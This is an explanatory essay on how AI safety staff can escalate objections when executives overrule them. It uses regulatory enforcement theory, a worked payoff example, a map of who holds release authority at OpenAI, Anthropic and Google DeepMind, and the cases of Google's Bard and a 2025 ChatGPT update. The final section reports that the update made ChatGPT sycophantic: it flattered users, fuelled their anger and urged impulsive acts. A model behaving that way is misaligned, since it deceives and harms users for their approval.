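# What AI safety staff can do when executives overrule them: the steps short of blocking a launch

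## Graded enforcement and why its top step matters

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each employs safety staff, who test, monitor, align or secure the models rather than build or sell them. (Aligning a model means training it to behave as its developers intend.) Most safety staff have only advisory authority, meaning they make recommendations that others may reject. Executives and, under some companies' rules, directors hold release authority, the power to decide whether and when a model is released. A safety researcher may therefore conclude that a release is unsafe, tell the executive in charge, and be overruled.

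She can escalate in roughly five steps, each of which tends to be harder on both sides than the one before.

The bottom step is advice. She explains the risk and recommends a change or a postponement. This takes some of her time and perhaps loses her a little goodwill, but it has almost no consequences for the company, since the executive can thank her and carry on. The next step is a documented objection. Before the decision, she puts her disagreement in a written record, such as a risk assessment, memo or email. Her name is now on a dissent that colleagues can read. The company holds a document that may reach a court or a journalist, and if the release does harm, the executive cannot claim that nobody warned him.

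She can appeal over his head to a more senior executive or to the directors. This damages her standing with a manager who may still write her next performance review, and he has to defend his decision to people who can overrule him. Delay is the first step that affects the launch itself. She can ask for it, or decline to sign off her tests as finished, but somebody with release authority usually has to agree. The company loses revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor, and she loses the goodwill of colleagues who have worked towards the date. The top step is public departure, in which she resigns and says why. She gives up her salary, any unvested shares and her access to the models. The company loses her knowledge, and may lose other staff, recruits and some of its credibility with legislators.

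### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of graded steps like these comes from the study of how governments regulate business. In the 1980s scholars and officials disagreed over whether inspectors should punish firms that break rules or persuade them to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argued that inspectors need to do both, starting with persuasion and imposing increasingly severe sanctions if it fails. In their example, an inspector first talks to the firm. If the firm still does not comply, the agency escalates to a warning letter, a civil fine, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. They drew the sequence as a pyramid because most enforcement should take place at the wide base and very little at the tip.

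They favor starting with persuasion partly because it costs less than litigation. A mining inspectorate that punishes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Firms that expect punishment also look for loopholes, and the state responds with ever more detailed rules. Where technology changes quickly, such rules go out of date before anyone can enforce them. The last reason is that many of the managers Braithwaite had spent years interviewing and observing in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies took their responsibilities seriously, even where neglecting them carried almost no legal risk. An inspector who treats such people as cheats insults them, and they resist.

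If enforcement relies on persuasion alone, a manager who cares only about profit will exploit it. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. He thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey, provided that the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. This is an administrator's impression, not a measurement, but it explains why the pyramid needs a sanction at the top, which matters mainly for its effect on firms that never face it.

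An enforcer with one enormous sanction also needs milder ones. Braithwaite's 1989 seminar paper *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* gives the example of an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. The penalty is so drastic that the agency cannot politically use it except in extraordinary cases, and the stations know this. An agency with intermediate penalties can match its response to the offence and escalate one step at a time. A safety researcher whose only serious option is resignation has the same problem as the first agency. She can hardly resign over every disputed test result, so an executive will take the possibility less seriously.

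Ayres and Braithwaite use the phrase "benign big gun" for a regulator that has very large powers, seldom or never uses them, and gets its way by talking. The phrase comes from a study of 96 Australian agencies. One cluster had powers such as taking over a bank or halting production on an oil rig, and its core members hardly ever used even the lesser power of prosecution. Observers described the broadcasting regulator's style as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the study could not establish whether these agencies achieved more than others, so the link between big powers and good results remained a hypothesis.

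Later work has qualified it. Mascini's *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) notes that regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out, and suggests that the pyramid appealed to practitioners partly because it endorsed the professional autonomy they wanted. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), Braithwaite himself retreated from the broadest version of the claim, concluding that the benign big gun fails as a general theory of regulating social action. Research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues had found that nonviolent resistance to regimes succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and that a violent wing makes a nonviolent movement less effective. A resignation is not an armed struggle, so the finding applies only loosely to a company dispute, but it does count against assuming that a harsher top step always makes the lower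 ones work better.

### Leaving and speaking up

For an employee, the top step is to leave. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways members can respond when an organisation goes wrong. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to put it right by speaking up (voice). Loyal members are more inclined to stay and argue. On the escalation ladder, every step from advice to the request for delay is voice, while a public departure combines exit with a final use of voice.

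Easy exit can weaken voice. Hirschman asked why anyone would speak up and get into trouble when they could simply leave. The damage is greatest when those who cared most leave. In his examples of Nigerian railways and public schools, the customers who cared most about quality went elsewhere. Their departure did not force the service to improve, and it lost the people most likely to complain.

At an AI company, a researcher with a good offer from another laboratory can credibly threaten to leave, which gives weight to her advice. But the offer also makes it easier for her to leave quietly before she has written a memo or appealed to anyone. Her departure can make the decision to overrule her more damaging to the company, but it also leaves one fewer person to object to the next release. Hirschman also remarked on the "extreme reluctance" of American public officials to resign in protest, so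 an executive may have some reason to doubt that an unhappy adviser will leave.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and only the order of the reasoning matters. Suppose launching on the planned date is worth 10 units more to the company than launching a month later, and the executive treats the company's gains and losses as his own. The researcher advises waiting a month. If the executive refuses, she will certainly put her objection in writing, which loses the company 1 unit. If he still refuses, she will certainly appeal to the directors, which loses the company 2 units. The directors may then order the delay, and the company loses the 10 units. If they do not, she may resign publicly, which loses the company 30 units. At any point before she resigns, the executive can give way, launch a month later and gain nothing.

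We can work out how the executive responds to the researcher's advice by reasoning backward from the last step. Suppose first that the top step is missing: the directors never order delays and the researcher will never leave. After a failed appeal, he launches and keeps his 10 units. The appeal reduces his payoff by 2 and her documented objection reduces it by 1, so refusing her advice is worth 8 to him just before the appeal and 7 when she gives the advice. He therefore refuses. But she can predict this too. If writing an objection and appealing would use up her goodwill and change nothing, she has little reason to do either, and he then keeps all 10. He could therefore ignore her advice from the start, however good it was.

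Now suppose that the directors order a delay one time in ten, and that otherwise there is a 30 per cent chance that she resigns. After a failed appeal, his expected loss from her resignation is 9, so launching is still worth 1 to him and he would go ahead. Before the appeal, he faces a certain loss of 2 from the appeal itself and a nine-in-ten chance of reaching a position worth 1. His expected payoff is minus 1.1, so he would rather give way than face the appeal. At the advice stage, he can see that if he refused, he would lose 1 unit from her written objection and then give way anyway. He therefore accepts the advice, and she neither writes a memo nor resigns.

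| Chance that directors order a delay | Chance that she then resigns if they do not | Value of holding firm after a failed appeal | Value before the appeal | Value when she gives advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 | 8 | 7 | Launch on time |
| 10% | 20% | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Launch on time |
| 10% | 30% | 1 | −1.1 | −1 | One-month delay |

With these figures, the decision changes once the chance of resignation passes about 22 per cent. If resignation were her only option, that chance would have to pass 33 per cent before the expected loss exceeded the 10 units at stake. The lower steps impose too small a loss to change the decision by themselves, but they reduce how believable the threat of resignation has to be.

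The result depends heavily on the assumption that she will keep escalating. If the executive thinks she is as likely as not to drop the matter after her memo, refusing is worth about 3.5 units to him even in the last row of the table, so he does best to refuse and wait. An objector can manage with an uncertain final step if she is known to persist through the middle ones, but the final step helps her little if she often stops halfway.

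The 30 per cent chance that she resigns needs explaining. Once the appeal has failed, her resignation will not stop the launch, and she will lose a good deal by it. A researcher who looked only to her own interest would stay, and an executive who believed that of her would put the chance at zero. Something else has to make the threat real, such as conscience, anger, another job or a promise made in front of colleagues. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such commitments to an army burning the bridges behind it to show the enemy that it cannot retreat. They also observe that a firm facing several possible sanctions finds it costly to work out how likely each one is, which leaves the regulator some room to bluff. British water pollution inspectors, whose fines were trivial, relied on this for years by talking up the humiliation of a court appearance, though a bluff of that sort lasts only until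 a firm tests it.

### An enforcer on the payroll

The pyramid fits a government inspector much better than a safety researcher, because a firm cannot dismiss its inspector, while an AI company pays the researcher, decides which models she may test and can end her contract. Each time she escalates, she gives the company a reason to act against her before she escalates again. Both sides can therefore threaten sanctions, but the company has most of the larger ones.

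Another difficulty is that a researcher can resign from a company only once. A regulator that punishes one firm severely in a famous case can benefit from the reputation for years. It can also forgive, returning to persuasion as soon as a firm complies, which Ayres and Braithwaite consider essential because it gives the firm a reason to reform. A researcher who has resigned cannot withdraw the sanction when the company changes course, and any reputation for firmness benefits the colleagues who remain, if anyone.

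Ayres and Braithwaite considered people in something like her position. They proposed that large firms write their own rules, with government approval, and employ internal compliance groups to enforce them. If management overruled the group, its director would have to tell the regulator, and failing to do so would be a crime. Management could not remove this final step because it would lie outside the company. Something similar already happened informally. Braithwaite often saw mine safety directors take a government inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask him to insist on it. A nursing home administrator told him that without the inspectors "we'd have no power with the proprietor."

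They also described a safeguard used at some American drug companies. The quality control director signs a written decision on each batch, and only the chief executive can overrule it, also in writing. This works because a single batch matters so little to a chief executive that it would be foolish to personally sign for the risk. A major model release matters much more, and a chief executive may well be willing to sign for it.

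Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that their safeguards could not fully guarantee an internal compliance group's independence. They wanted compliance superiors, rather than the managers under scrutiny, to control hiring, firing and bonuses, and they suggested requiring firms to tell the regulator why they had dismissed a compliance director. Management could still put pressure on the group through its budget, travel approvals and offices. But Braithwaite had seen many tough compliance groups in the drug, coal and nursing home industries frequently win arguments with executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety. Internal enforcement is therefore possible, but those industries also had government inspectors.

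### Which disputes become public

Evidence about how the ladder works inside AI companies comes mostly from disputes that reached the press, and these are not a fair sample. An executive and a researcher don't have much reason to tell a reporter that he accepted her advice and delayed a launch by two weeks. The press is more likely to cover a dispute if he overrules her and she resigns, or the product then fails in public. Ayres and Braithwaite noticed something similar in business regulation. Disastrous encounters became widely known and scholars wrote books about them, while anyone who sat through ordinary inspections saw a good deal of reasonable conduct on both sides.

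The worked example shows why the distortion may be large. In the row where the researcher gets her way, she does so at the first step and leaves no trace. If the ladder worked well, there would be few memos, fewer appeals and hardly any resignations, so outsiders would find it difficult to tell the company from one where nobody objected. Some overruled objections also stay hidden because the objector keeps her job and says nothing. Published cases can therefore show what happened when a particular person took a particular step, but not how often executives accept safety advice. Even if newspapers report a run of defeats, there may have been a fair number of successes that went unreported.

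## Who has the final say on a release at each company

Suppose a company is two weeks from launching a new model that is good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company has trained the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, and it monitors users in case someone gets around the refusals. A tester discovers that a short series of ordinary-looking requests defeats both safeguards, and she recommends postponing the launch until the safeguards work. Who reads her report and who can reject her recommendation depend on the company.

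### OpenAI: from the tester to the chief executive

OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the tester's model is at that level, her finding is directly relevant to whether the launch would comply with company policy.

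If she had instead found that a chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, the problem could be serious and still fall outside all three categories. She would then have to rely on OpenAI's other safety processes.

Her cyber finding belongs in a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and what the evidence leaves uncertain. The report does not have to include the tester's own opinion on whether to launch. If she wants that on record, she has to write it down separately.

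The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI can ask it to consider an urgent risk on a fast track, which would help with only two weeks left. The group also aims to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so if the tester asks for a month's delay, it might instead recommend launching on time to fewer customers.

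OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so the group depends on the executives it advises. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a chair who disagrees with the tester can have the group take the opposite position.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot stop a launch, even if it supports a staff member who objects. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and it can approve the group's advice, reject it, or decide without it. OpenAI says the SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster", so members cannot hold up a launch by withholding their recommendation.

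OpenAI promises not to release a poorly protected model, but the chief executive has the last word on whether the safeguards are good enough. He can read the group's warning, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and launch in the belief that he is following the policy. He may also be able to cite competition, because OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

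OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning. An employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European legal requirements, and it was in force by May 2026. It adds another document, in which OpenAI explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might make that explanation out of date. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee these risks in the EU, but OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it decides on releases.

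After an accident, an investigator could compare the SAG's advice with the company's justification, which makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance. The record-keeping rules require less than the drug-company practice that Ayres and Braithwaite described, in which a chief executive had to overrule the quality control director in writing. OpenAI's chief executive does not have to sign a rejection of the SAG's advice or answer its objections one by one.

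The tester can bypass her manager by using OpenAI's internal procedure for raising concerns. It covers possible violations of the *Preparedness Framework* and complaints about how the company carries it out, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate them. This would be useful if a manager had left her finding out of the Safeguards Report. She has a weaker case if everybody read the finding and the chief executive judged the risk differently, and she would have to go to the directors to challenge that judgement.

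### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after an earlier board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors originally on it were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). The committee was to make recommendations to the full board. If a tester had appealed to it against one of Altman's decisions, Altman would have been among those hearing the appeal.

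Within four months, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024) that the SSC would become an independent committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman was no longer on it. OpenAI also gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

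In October 2025 the role of OpenAI's safety committee became part of agreements with two state governments. OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Directors of such a corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, allowed the change in return for formal commitments. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. Kolter, who leads the committee, would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He could still attend all the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive about AI safety decisions. He is the only person besides Bonta named in the California memorandum.

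Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Their main effect may therefore be to make those powers harder to withdraw. Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could have weakened the committee by changing its own arrangements, but two attorneys general now hold written commitments about it. Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme for compliance groups went further by requiring the group's director to report being overruled. O'Brien reports no requirement in the agreements that anyone tell either attorney general when OpenAI's chief executive rejects the SAG's advice.

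It is less clear how the committee would stop a launch. In 2024 OpenAI said that the committee and the full board had the authority to delay one. Seven months later, OpenAI wrote in the *Preparedness Framework* that the committee can review decisions and demand reports, while "the Board may reverse a decision". O'Brien writes that the committee can halt releases, but Kolter said in the interview that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

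A request is weaker than an order, though he may have used the word loosely, and an executive would be unwise to ignore a request from directors who could later reverse his decision. But the difference would matter to a tester with two weeks left before launch. If the four members can order a delay themselves, she needs to persuade three of them, assuming they vote by majority. If they need the full board, they have to win over other directors in that time.

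O'Brien also asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. The earlier worked example assumed that directors order a delay one time in ten, and his answer gives outsiders no basis for that figure or any other. The committee's power may still matter inside OpenAI, though the public cannot check. Executives there presumably know how the committee has behaved, and if it has made them wait before, they will take the next appeal seriously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors take them seriously, or could turn out to be just words on paper.

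The tester may also have difficulty getting her case to the committee. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leadership briefs the committee on safety tests before major releases, so an executive who rejected her advice may be the one presenting it. OpenAI promised that the committee would also have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, who could raise her case, but the announcement gave no individual employee a right to a hearing.

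OpenAI may soon change parts of this procedure. The company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass at each stage from training to release. Staff "may" review the conclusions with the SAG, and the SSC oversees them. Taken literally, that makes the SAG's involvement optional, whereas the 2025 framework gave the group a part in every deployment it covered. A public summary is weak evidence of such a change, but a tester would want to check the new framework's wording when it appears.

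### Anthropic: the policy and its officer

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links the capabilities of its models to the safeguards they need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic loosened that commitment in a February 2026 rewrite. The latest version in its public record of revisions is 3.3, effective 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). In an April revision, the company clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. The tester can therefore ask for a pause, but she may have to persuade the company on the merits rather than cite a rule that requires one.

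Under the 2025 policy, two people at Anthropic jointly made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient and settled questions about its release. They were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic's summaries of the 2026 revisions do not mention moving that decision to anyone else. This arrangement gives a safety official more formal power than any member of OpenAI's SAG has. But the officer works for Anthropic, and it would take courage to refuse to approve a launch that the chief executive wanted.

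The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also promised a process for staff to notify the officer anonymously of possible breaches. That protects a tester whose manager has hidden her results. It is less helpful if she thinks the officer made the wrong decision, since her complaint would go to that same officer. Anthropic released an updated policy on reporting and retaliation to staff in February 2026 and described it publicly in March. It adds more channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

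These channels are for breaches of the RSP. The tester could use them if Anthropic had skipped a required test or left her results out of its assessment. If the company had considered her evidence and concluded that the risk was acceptable, she could report that she disagreed, but there might be no breach. The more a policy relies on executives' judgement, the fewer of their decisions an employee can challenge as violations.

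Version 3 of the policy also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic quantifies the risks from all its deployed models. These may include her finding in some form, but they describe the company's overall assessment, so she would still be wise to keep her own written objection.

### Anthropic's directors, trustees and founders

The chief executive answers to a board of seven directors. As at most companies, the board can tell him to postpone a launch and can replace him if he refuses. Its safety and risk committee's members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The tester could try to reach them, and they would then have to decide whether to take up her case with the other directors, who include Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president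 and the chair of its board.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chose most of the directors. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chaired the trust in October. Anthropic explained in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. That arrangement was still in place on 19 November, the day trading began, when The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put the trust's share of the board at four of seven directors.

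The trust cannot order Anthropic to delay a model, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the filing gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive either. Its influence depends on its four directors. For the tester to succeed this way, the trustees would have to learn of her finding, agree with her, and either persuade their directors to act or replace them with people who would. The board could then order the delay. Each step could fail or take too long. The threat of replacing directors is more useful against a pattern of decisions over several months than against a launch two weeks away.

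In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic also has to brief them regularly. If they learned of the tester's finding from a briefing, they could request an outside review before deciding whether to press the directors. The change did not give them a veto over releases.

The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC. Those matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that block, so Dario Amodei cannot control it alone. Ordinary investors cannot outvote either the founders or the trust, so a shareholder angry about a delayed launch could sell their shares but could not vote in a board that would launch sooner.

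Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing by a writer who covers AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of share that lets them vote on certain limited matters. If he is right, trustees who wanted to block an important model would have to consider how the staff would react. That might help a tester who had many colleagues on her side, but if most of the staff wanted the launch, it would weaken the trustees who agreed with her.

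The public listing also makes a delay more expensive for the people who decide on it. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei holds about 245 million shares, including some options, which would be worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If the share price fell after a postponed launch, he would lose a great deal on paper, while the trustees would lose nothing.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as promising not to bend to business pressure. The tester could quote the promise in her memo, which would make overruling her more embarrassing for him if the memo became public. But she would still need his agreement, or the board's, to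 postpone the release.

### Google DeepMind

Unlike the other two, Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company. Its policy on dangerous capabilities is the Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, the company committed to a review before the general release of any model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. Staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and an appropriate governance body must find it adequate.

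If the tester's model had reached such a level, her finding would undermine the safety case, and the reviewers could hold up the release by rejecting that case. On paper, this is a stronger power than OpenAI gives the SAG. The framework named three bodies that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. It did not specify which would handle a given case. In April 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who was in charge of the company's responsible AI work, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

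These councils consist of insiders, and the 2025 framework gave individual testers no right to appeal their decisions. If a council accepted the safety case despite a tester's finding, she would have to take her objection up the ordinary management chain, which changed in August 2026.

Nolan (2026) describes the reorganisation of Google DeepMind in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder, gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, put Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, in charge of daily operations as a senior vice president reporting directly to him. Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive of DeepMind.

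Before August, a tester whom Kavukcuoglu had overruled could have appealed to Hassabis, who, as head of the laboratory, could have argued her case with Pichai. Now the next person above Kavukcuoglu is Pichai, who runs all of Google. She can still approach Hassabis informally, but his new job covers science and long-term strategy, and Nolan does not report that he kept any authority over releases.

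Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to the company's California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Both accounts could be partly true, since a lab can choose its own research and still have little freedom to postpone a product. Neither account covers the safety councils, so they are not evidence that the reorganisation abolished the councils or reduced their powers.

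By early August, Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's next major model, had missed three release deadlines, and the company was behind OpenAI and Anthropic on coding tests. Engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding enough, which is a commercial problem. Google was evidently able to postpone a model that was not ready, but a tester who asked for another two weeks would have added to a delay that executives already wanted to end.

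### Who can block and who can only ask

The table applies these rules to the tester's finding. "Block" means that a person or body can prevent the launch, even if there is no reported case of them doing so.

| Company | Person or body | Power over the launch | How the tester's finding reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or his designee | Can block | Through the SAG's recommendation |
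| OpenAI | SSC | Can block by delaying, though it may need the full board | Through leadership's briefings or contact with safety teams |
| OpenAI | Full board | Can block by reversing the decision | Through the SSC or periodic briefings |
| Anthropic | Chief executive | Can block | Through the company's internal assessment |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Shared the decision with the chief executive under the 2025 policy | Through the same assessment, or a report of a breach |
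| Anthropic | Board | Can block by instructing or replacing the chief executive | Through management or an appeal to directors |
| Google DeepMind | Safety councils | Can block by rejecting the safety case under the 2025 framework, for models at a critical capability level | Through the safety case |
| Google DeepMind | Kavukcuoglu, and Pichai above him | Can block as the executives in charge | Through the management line |
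| Anthropic | LTBT | Cannot block directly, but can replace four of the seven directors | Through company briefings or an outside review |
| OpenAI | SAG | Can only ask | Through the Safeguards Report |
| All three | The tester | Can only ask | She made the finding |

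## Objections recorded before launch: Google's Bard and a ChatGPT update

A tester who can't block a launch can still write down her objection beforehand. Two reviewers at Google did so in March 2023, but the company still released its chatbot, Bard. OpenAI also went ahead with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 after staff testing it said that something about it felt wrong.

### Bard's risk assessment

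Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020, but three people with knowledge of the process told the New York Times that Google had considered it too risky to release. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's senior leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022.

Two newspaper investigations from April 2023 describe what followed. The New York Times drew on 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft for an article that also ran in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Bloomberg drew on 18 current and former Google workers for a report that also ran in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*. Most of these people spoke anonymously.

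The pressure to launch began well before the reviewers wrote anything. Jen Gennai ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles, and in December she told her staff that they might have to compromise. Google scored products on their readiness for release. Engineers still had to reach 100 per cent on child safety, but she suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the executives on the council that reviewed advanced technology and told them that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai recalled Walker asking for their concerns and adding, "Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

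In February a Google employee posted a note to an internal message group, calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts. Google also asked employees to test the chatbot. One reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

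In March two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. They believed that Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready, despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

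Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so it was not the reviewers' place to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". In a statement to Bloomberg, she said the decision was not hers alone and that she had sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

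The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the replies the newspapers printed, Gennai did not deny removing the recommendation, and her point about the reviewers' role explains why she might have done so. She could also have lengthened the list of risks while describing some as less severe. Neither newspaper printed the two versions, so readers cannot judge whether her corrections were fair. But if the Times's sources are right, the senior leaders received an analysis without the reviewers' conclusion. Some leaders may have heard about it anyway, but the process Gennai described did not require anyone to tell them that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch.

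The word "experiment" was therefore useful to Google in two ways. Employees told Bloomberg that the company's leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of a product with that label. According to Gennai, the label also meant that reviewers could list risks but not recommend against release. Someone still has to judge whether even a small trial is safe enough, and the reviewers had examined Bard for the risks relevant to that judgment. There is a reasonable case for a lower standard in a small trial, since fewer people can come to harm and the company can withdraw the product.

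Google said that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debate. If so, the objectors influenced the terms of the launch, though they did not stop it. Fortune (2023) reported on launch day that Google was limiting how much users could interact with Bard and keeping it on a separate site from its search engine. However, Microsoft had already restricted its own chatbot after journalists published its alarming replies, so Google had good reason to limit Bard whatever its reviewers wrote.

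In early 2024, the group that reviewed Bard lost its leader, Gennai, and Google moved 90 per cent of the group's staff to the trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that a Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form. Neither article links the changes to Bard.

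### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The fault in OpenAI's update was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please its users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Flattery is its mildest form. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Users are poor judges of flattery from a chatbot because many of them enjoy it. The Tom's Guide article *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of how 11 models respond to personal dilemmas. The models sided with the user 49 per cent more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced they were right.

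OpenAI had built some of that preference into the update. It trains ChatGPT partly by having the model write answers, scoring them in several ways and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update to GPT-4o, a model it had launched in May 2024, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

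Before the launch, OpenAI had two kinds of evidence. The first was numerical. Offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of questions, looked good on the whole, and so did A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings and behaviour with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees told them that users preferred the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

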